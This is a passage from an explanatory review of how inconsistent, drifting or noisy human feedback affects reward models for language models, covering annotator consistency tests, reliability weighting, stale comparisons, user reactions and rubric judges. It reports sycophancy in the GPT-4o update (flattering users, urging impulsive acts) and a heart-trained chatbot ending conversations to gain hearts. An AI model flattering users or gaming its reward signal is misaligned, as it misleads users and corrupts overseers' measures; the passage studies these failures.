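Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different answers to the same item, for no plausible reason | Leave out, or give little weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever came to mind | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
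| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A high score for an obvious failure, or answers that depend on the order | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not fully formed | Similar answers across times and wordings | Use for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three main tests: repeating the item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, and presenting the options in a different order. A further test is whether someone takes a consistent position across different items about the same value. The types of response overlap, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same answers.

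The table does not cover people whose standards change. An owner whose rating of the same detour fell from +6 to −3 would fail the repetition test and might seem to have no preference. Checking the direction of the changes would help distinguish a rising standard, which lowers most repeated ratings, from random answers, which move both up and down. Repeating comparisons as well as ratings would also help. On Chatbot Arena, voters rejected more answers during 2024 but picked the stronger model as often as before.

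### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom went on to chat with language models and rate the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

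Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 | 16.3 |
| Share of inconsistent pairs for the median person | 56% | 37% |

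These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the person may have given different scores because the replies differed. The 56% may also include pairs with different replies. It is close to the 55% that Ghafouri and colleagues found in a much larger set of 43,933 pairs, which seems to require matching prompts but not matching replies.

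For a stricter test, they took the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another had given 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. But the classification depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings counted as non-attitudes almost by definition.

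These pairs also don't clearly show opinions changing over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people rate two replies from the same model side by side, and the replies can be identical. An untouched slider records a 50, which could explain the middle score for "Hello". Three other published examples also pair a high score with exactly 50. Kirk and colleagues compared scores for identical replies to the same prompt, most of which had appeared together. One person's scores typically differed by only 1 point, though the average difference was 5.8. Scores from different people differed by 35.4 points on average. Large contradictions therefore seem to be the exception, but scores given at the same moment can't show whether opinions last for months.

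The 673 pairs of ratings from PluriHarms cover just seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of these seven, the requests differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as one asking for more graphic cruelty. For the three that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

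In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average ratings for these two requests differed by 15 points, compared with about 1 point or less for the other two pairs of equivalent requests. Random answers would not push the average in one direction, so either the wording swayed many people or they saw a real difference between the requests.

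### Removing the least consistent people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings.

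A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across themes. The more consistent half of annotators, those with lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Keeping only their ratings would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

To test how annotators' consistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may combine both comparisons.

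A person can also have a high ratio without giving contradictory answers. Suppose one person rates five privacy requests at 20 each and five weapons requests at 80 each, which gives a ratio of 0. Another person judges each request by its details and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. That ratio is about 1.1, although this person might give exactly the same ratings a month later. The ratio could mislead in this way in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from harmless to harmful. The results therefore show that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but not that the excluded half lacked opinions.

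### How much signal remains

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements are stable, especially when one answer is clearly better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers kept the judgements of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they usually agreed. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, also found that people repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. But that test involved only ten people over three days, and the difference could be due to chance.

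Inconsistent choices can be informative too. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores A about 1.1 points higher. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable, but the same 75% can arise without any preference between A and B. Someone who always picks the first answer shown will choose A 75% of the time if A appears first 75% of the time. Randomising the order would lower this to 50% and show that the person had no preference between them.

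Averaging over many people makes the results more reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies, then repeatedly split their judgements into random halves. The two halves gave nearly the same overall preferences (reliability of about 0.97). However, if one wording influences everyone the same way, both halves will contain the same bias.

Removing inconsistent people may also remove minority views. In PluriHarms, it would mainly remove people who considered the requests less harmful. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, though such traits explained little of the variation. Removing inconsistent people would probably not exclude a particular demographic group, because Ghafouri and colleagues found no trait that predicted inconsistency well.

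The risk is greater when researchers judge annotators by how well they agree with others. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* excluded one of its six annotators for agreeing too little with the rest. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead suggests giving people some items twice and comparing each person's two answers. Someone with an unusual but settled view would pass this test, but someone whose standard had changed between ratings might not.

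### Weighting people by reliability

Developers can also keep everyone's answers and give more weight to people who seem reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization). It assumes that each comparison has a true label, which can be "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and that annotators report this label with different amounts of error. The probability that the true label is t is

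P(t | votes) ∝ π(t) × ∏ Cⱼ(t, voteⱼ).

Here π(t) is how common label t is overall, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that annotator j votes k when the truth is t. RGPO alternates between two steps until the estimates settle:

1. It uses the current estimates of π and C to calculate the probability of each true label for every comparison.
2. It uses these probabilities to estimate π and each annotator's C again.

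An annotator's reliability is their probability of voting correctly, averaged over the three possible true labels. Suppose three annotators with a reliability of 0.5 vote for A and two with a reliability of 0.9 vote for B. If their errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels and all three labels are equally common, B has a 97% probability of being better, despite losing the vote.

RGPO then discards comparisons it considers ties and trains the language model on the rest, giving each a weight of

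½ × (1 + tanh(s/λ)).

The number s is 1 if everyone who picked a winner agrees and 0 if their reliability-weighted votes are evenly split. The parameter λ controls how quickly the weight rises with s. At λ = 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5. In the example, the weighted votes are split 45% to 55%, so the comparison gets a weight of only 0.5, even though RGPO gives its label a 97% probability of being correct.

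Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three existing training methods and tested it with two small language models and two sets of human judgements. On two benchmarks, a language model judged the trained models' answers against those of older GPT-4 models. RGPO improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them significantly, and lowered the other four. For example, with one standard training method, the win rate on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Some of the largest gains came where training without RGPO had badly damaged a model, and even with RGPO, several of these models scored below their untrained versions.

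Most of the benefit seems to come from estimating the labels. In a test with one model, using only the estimated labels gave a win rate of 45.4% on the difficult questions, while using only the agreement weights gave 42.5%, slightly below ordinary training. Estimating the labels also raised the share of ties from 12% of comparisons to 29% in one dataset and 32% in the other, so RGPO may help partly by removing comparisons without a clear winner. Removing the comparisons that annotators felt least confident about helped less.

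### A reliable trainer whose standard moves

RGPO's label can come from a direct choice or from the difference between two scores by the same person. If the person gives both scores at about the same time, any drift in their standard cancels out, as in Pref-GUIDE, and doesn't lower their estimated reliability.

The standard can still affect the result through ties. RGPO takes a tie to mean that two answers are equally good, but someone with a high standard may refuse to choose because both are bad. Suppose a trainer always identifies the better answer in spring, but in summer rejects both answers in half of the comparisons that have a winner. If developers record these rejections as ties, the trainer's ratings over the two seasons are correct for 75% of the comparisons with a winner and 100% of the true ties. The estimated reliability falls from 1 to (0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/3, or about 0.83, although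 the trainer can still tell which answer is better.

The problem would be greater if developers applied the same approach to ratings of single attempts. Suppose five trainers judge whether a detour worth 6 is acceptable. Four always use a threshold of 5, while the fifth raises theirs from 5 to 8 in summer. The method would treat the majority's answer as correct and count every one of the fifth trainer's summer judgements as an error. It would then give less weight to all of this trainer's judgements, including those from spring. Estimating reliability separately for each season would avoid reducing the weight of the spring judgements.

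If all five trainers raise their thresholds together, they still agree with one another, so the method rates them all as reliable and treats the detours as acceptable in spring but unacceptable in summer. Agreement between trainers can't reveal a change they all share. To detect it, developers would need to have the trainers rate some of the spring detours again in summer.

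## What a moving standard does to language models trained on human ratings

Chatbot developers usually gather human judgements of one model's answers, use them to train a better model, and then gather judgements of that one. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen successive versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They kept adding new judgements to the old ones and retraining their reward model on the whole collection.

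Annotators may have grown used to better answers by the later rounds, as voters on Chatbot Arena did. If developers pool the labels across rounds, the reward model's training data doesn't include which standard the annotator used for each one.

### Two rounds of labels

Suppose annotators label answers to one question as acceptable or unacceptable. Their threshold is 5 in the first round and 8 in the second. The numbers are invented:

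| Answer | Worth | Accepted in round 1 | Accepted in round 2 | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 of 50 | – | 0% |
| Correct but rambling | 6 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 10 | 83% |
| Clear but missing a detail | 7 | – | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Clear and complete | 10 | – | 40 of 40 | 100% |

Each of these labels was correct by the standard of its round, but a reward model that learns to predict them will score the rambling answer far above the clear answer that is missing a detail, even though the clear one is better. It will also score the clear answer no higher than a wrong one.

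Comparisons within each round would not conflict. In the first round, the rambling answer beats the wrong one. In the second, the complete answer beats the one with a missing detail, which beats the rambling one. Together, these comparisons put all four kinds of answer in the right order, but only because rambling answers appear in both rounds.

Now suppose the newer model never rambles. Annotators prefer the rambling answer to the wrong one 88% of the time, and the complete answer to the incomplete one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these gaps are 2 points and 1 point, so both of these sets of scores fit equally well:

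| | Wrong | Rambling | Missing a detail | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second set | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In the second set, a complete answer scores no better than a wrong one. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. We therefore can't tell how the two rounds' scores relate without a comparison across them. If annotators also prefer the incomplete answer to the rambling one 73% of the time, the incomplete answer must score 3, and only the first set fits.

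A real reward model also scores answers by features they share, such as length, so it can estimate how the rounds relate. Comparing old answers with new ones tests that estimate. A fixed opponent can also link the rounds. Nie and colleagues had people compare their models with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and their models' share of wins rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. If GPT-4o stayed the same, the Bradley–Terry model implies that version 7 would beat version 3 about 59% of the time, even if the judges had become stricter between versions.

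### What developers do with old comparisons

Nie and colleagues checked whether their batches of comparisons conflicted. They trained four reward models, each on all the data available up to a certain date, and measured how often each one predicted the annotators' choices in different batches:

| Trained on data up to | September batch | December batch | All batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
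| October 2024 | 71.5% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

Adding the December judgements did not lower accuracy on the September batch, which suggests that the two sets did not contradict each other. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines almost constant. However, a higher standard cancels out when it applies to both answers in a comparison, so accuracy might not have fallen even if the annotators had become stricter. The test also covers only about three months and leaves out the yes-or-no questions that annotators answered about single responses.

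The rating guidelines changed after one version of the model overused emojis. Unlike a higher standard, this changed which answer should win, so older comparisons that favoured emojis could contradict newer ones.

Noise can also hide such conflicts. In another test, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59.0% to 60.2% on pairs labelled by one randomly chosen annotator. A developer using single labels to look for drift might miss it.

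Other developers select old data by age or quality. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 mainly on the most recent batches of comparisons, so that the data resembled the current model's answers. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends collecting a new set of comparisons for each round if there are enough people to label them. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes training a reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality examples, which other reward models had relabelled, and then on about 350,000 high-quality ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers kept 26 million comparisons and discarded 14 million. In an experimental version, they reused some of the discarded ones with the winner and loser swapped.

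Fresh data can help even when people's standards haven't changed. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, is the most direct study of outdated comparisons. It uses corrections that translators had made to the output of older translation systems. Each correction was better than the original, but usually worse than what a newer model could produce. The corrections still contained useful lessons, such as replacing formal Hindi words with conversational ones.

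A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It can do this by making the preferred answer more likely, which here would teach the model to imitate a translation worse than its own. StalePO changes the training in three ways:

1. It tends to lower the probability of both old translations, but lowers that of the rejected one more.
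2. It adds a penalty if the model's own original translation becomes less likely than before training.
3. It limits how far the model's predictions can shift at each word or part of a word.

Dhaipule and colleagues used a language model to check English-to-Hindi translations for seven qualities. StalePO raised the share that passed every check by 14.9 percentage points, while DPO made no clear difference (−0.4 points). The first two changes alone raised it by 7.4 points. Professional translators confirmed most of StalePO's gain, measuring it at 13.8 points, but also found that accuracy fell by 3.5 points. For English-to-Turkish, where the researchers had not selected corrections for style, the gain was 4.6 points. A model can therefore learn how to improve from an old comparison even when the preferred answer is no longer worth copying.

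### Hearts, thumbs and corrections

Paid annotators follow guidelines and often compare two answers, but an ordinary user who gives a thumbs-up rates only one answer, by a standard developers don't know.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Users did so for about 0.1% of answers. The reward model treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, even if the user was satisfied with it.

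They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random, they measured how often people gave hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
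| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. A moving standard does not explain these differences, because people used all three versions over the same period. But the test can't show whether users would still give more hearts after getting used to the warmer tone.

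Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer, which favours long answers over useful questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer. Here the standard varies with the situation rather than over time. They used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward.

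Users also correct chatbots in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such feedback improved results on MTBench, a test of chatbot answers, but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that the feedback itself was useful. They had a large and a small language model revise faulty answers with and without a comment:

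| Faults fixed | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge decided whether each fault was gone. Its agreement with human checkers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real conversations, so the last two rows are much less certain.

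Comments can also show why someone is dissatisfied. An AI classifier judged that 47.9% of the critical comments in real conversations applied to anyone asking the same question. Others were personal, such as a user's request that a pasta recipe be vegan. A thumbs-down would look the same in both cases.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem.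 OpenAI does not estimate how much each change contributed.

A moving standard could explain part of this. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. If users enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it, their early ratings exaggerate its value. Pooling thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from months when users had different standards could also have distorted the reward. But OpenAI does not report that users' standards changed or that old and new ratings conflicted.

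The same failure could happen with a fixed standard. Suppose flattery adds 3 points to a user's rating. A candid answer worth 8 gets 8 − b, while a flattering answer worth 6 gets 6 + 3 − b = 9 − b. The flattering answer is rated 1 point higher whatever the standard b is, so neither comparing the two answers directly nor correcting for drift would help.

OpenAI's tests before the release are consistent with this explanation. In A/B tests, which measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

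### Scoring answers in groups

The way developers use a reward model also affects how much its errors matter. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a language model write several answers to the same prompt. It then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

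If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the reward model scores every answer to this prompt 3 points lower, the advantages stay the same. If it exaggerates every difference by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation removes that effect too.

This is useful because scores for different prompts are often not comparable. Nie and colleagues tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average scores. But longer conversations systematically scored lower, so this method selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. They instead chose prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

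GRPO itself scores answers against a moving standard, the average reward of their group. In the garden, a detour earns 4.5 more than the group's average of 1.5 when the other three walks go through the flowerbeds, but 3 less than the average of 9 when the other three follow the shortest route. The moving standard does no harm if the learner uses each advantage to adjust the policy that produced the group, as COACH does with a trainer's comments.

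However, GRPO can't correct a reward model that ranks the answers wrongly. If a group has two rambling answers and two clear ones that miss a detail, as in the earlier example, their scores are 0.83, 0.83, 0 and 0. Their advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the model learns to ramble.

GRPO also doesn't measure whether the best answer in a group is good enough. If all the scores are nearly equal, dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny random differences into large advantages.

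Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with a version of DPO that learns from the model's new answers. GRPO increased how regularly people used the product by 1.52%. They suggest GRPO learned more because it used the scores of all the answers. The test does not show whether removing a shared offset contributed.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Another way to keep the standard fixed is to write it down. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge checks an answer against each point. If neither the rubric nor the judge changes, the same answer should get about the same score in March and in June.

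Several methods from 2026 deliberately change the rubric during training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem about a rectangle. At step 50 of training, the rubric dealt mainly with the outcome. At step 350, it also included intermediate equations, such as A = 24x − x². At step 700, it had separate criteria for the setup, the optimisation, the geometric justification, the final value and the presentation. Although the judge stayed the same, an answer with the right area but no working could score well at step 50 and lose points at step 350.

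One reason to change a rubric is that it stops being useful when every answer satisfies it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) revises a rubric only if the rubric fails to distinguish two answers and the judge can confirm from the text that at least one has a fault. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) rejects a new criterion if it never catches a failed attempt, or if nearly all attempts violate it, including successful ones. It reassesses the accepted criteria after every round.

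Such changes can make a rubric more complete as well as stricter. In *SkillCoach* (2026), revised rubrics covered 83.7% of the key points people had identified, and the originals covered 71.6%, as scored by an AI judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more conservative method, which may clarify the wording of a criterion but must not add or weaken a requirement.

Developers can handle a changing rubric more easily than a person's changing standard because they can save every version of the rubric and rescore old answers with the latest one.

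A judge with a fixed standard can still be consistently wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which only the revision made with the user's comment fixed the fault, then asked an AI judge whether that revision or the one made without the comment was better. For planted faults, the judge chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. For real conversations, it did so in 34% and 54% of cases. Otherwise, it called a tie or chose the faulty answer.

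They also had the large model judge the small model's planted-fault revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault without a comment, but only 72.2% when it had needed one. An AI judge may therefore miss some of the faults for which user feedback is most valuable.

### When people really change their minds

Sometimes a change in someone's ratings reflects a change in what they want. If the dog's owner replaces the flowerbeds with a lawn, the dog no longer needs to stay off that ground. Correcting the new ratings to match the old ones would then preserve a preference the owner no longer has.

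Asking users to repeat old comparisons can help distinguish a changed preference from a higher standard, because a higher standard leaves the order of two answers unchanged. If a user preferred long answers in March but repeatedly chooses short ones in June, the preference has probably changed. A higher standard can also be worth following, since it may mean an answer that used to be good enough no longer is.

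*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep written notes about each user's preferences. If the notes do not cover a request, the assistant asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it updates the notes. Suppose the notes list Coke as a user's favourite drink, but the user now prefers Sprite. The assistant has no reason to ask, so it will keep bringing Coke until the user corrects it.

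Liang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a user makes T requests and changes preferences at most K times, and the assistant otherwise has enough information to act correctly. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T, because the assistant can't detect when preferences change. If the user corrects every mistake, the assistant makes at most one mistake per change, so it makes at most four over 1,000 requests with four changes.

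The proof assumes that every correction reveals the right action. If users sometimes give careless corrections, an assistant that immediately rewrites its notes will introduce new errors.

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues simulated 40 users of a household robot and 20 online shoppers. Language models played the users from written profiles, although a fixed program judged the purchases. After the assistants had learned each user's preferences and taken a test, the researchers altered the profiles, let the assistants learn again, and gave them a second test. The table shows the share of tasks they completed correctly in each test, when they received no feedback:

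| Assistant | Household, before | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that could only ask questions relied on outdated notes after the change, rarely asked anything, and did worse than an assistant with no memory. In the shopping tasks, it did much better than the assistant with no memory, so outdated notes are not always worse than none. Assistants that received corrections did best in both settings.

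These simulated users changed their preferences abruptly and could explain what was wrong. Real users' preferences may change gradually, and a thumbs-down does not show what the user now prefers.

A developer who has only comparisons can give older ones less weight. Llama 3's reliance on recent batches is a simple form of this. A more gradual method halves the weight of a comparison every h months:

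weight = 0.5^(age/h).

Suppose a user has chosen long answers over short ones for two years and then starts choosing short ones, making the same number of comparisons every month. If all comparisons count equally, the short answers need another two years to catch up. With h = 3, they catch up in just under three months.

Discounting old comparisons prevents the learner from benefiting fully from a long record. With h = 3, careless errors affect the result as much as they would in an ordinary average of about nine months of comparisons, however many years of data there are. Discounting also wastes information if the user's standard has risen but nothing else has changed. Developers could include some old comparisons in each new round and shorten h only when people start to reverse their earlier choices.
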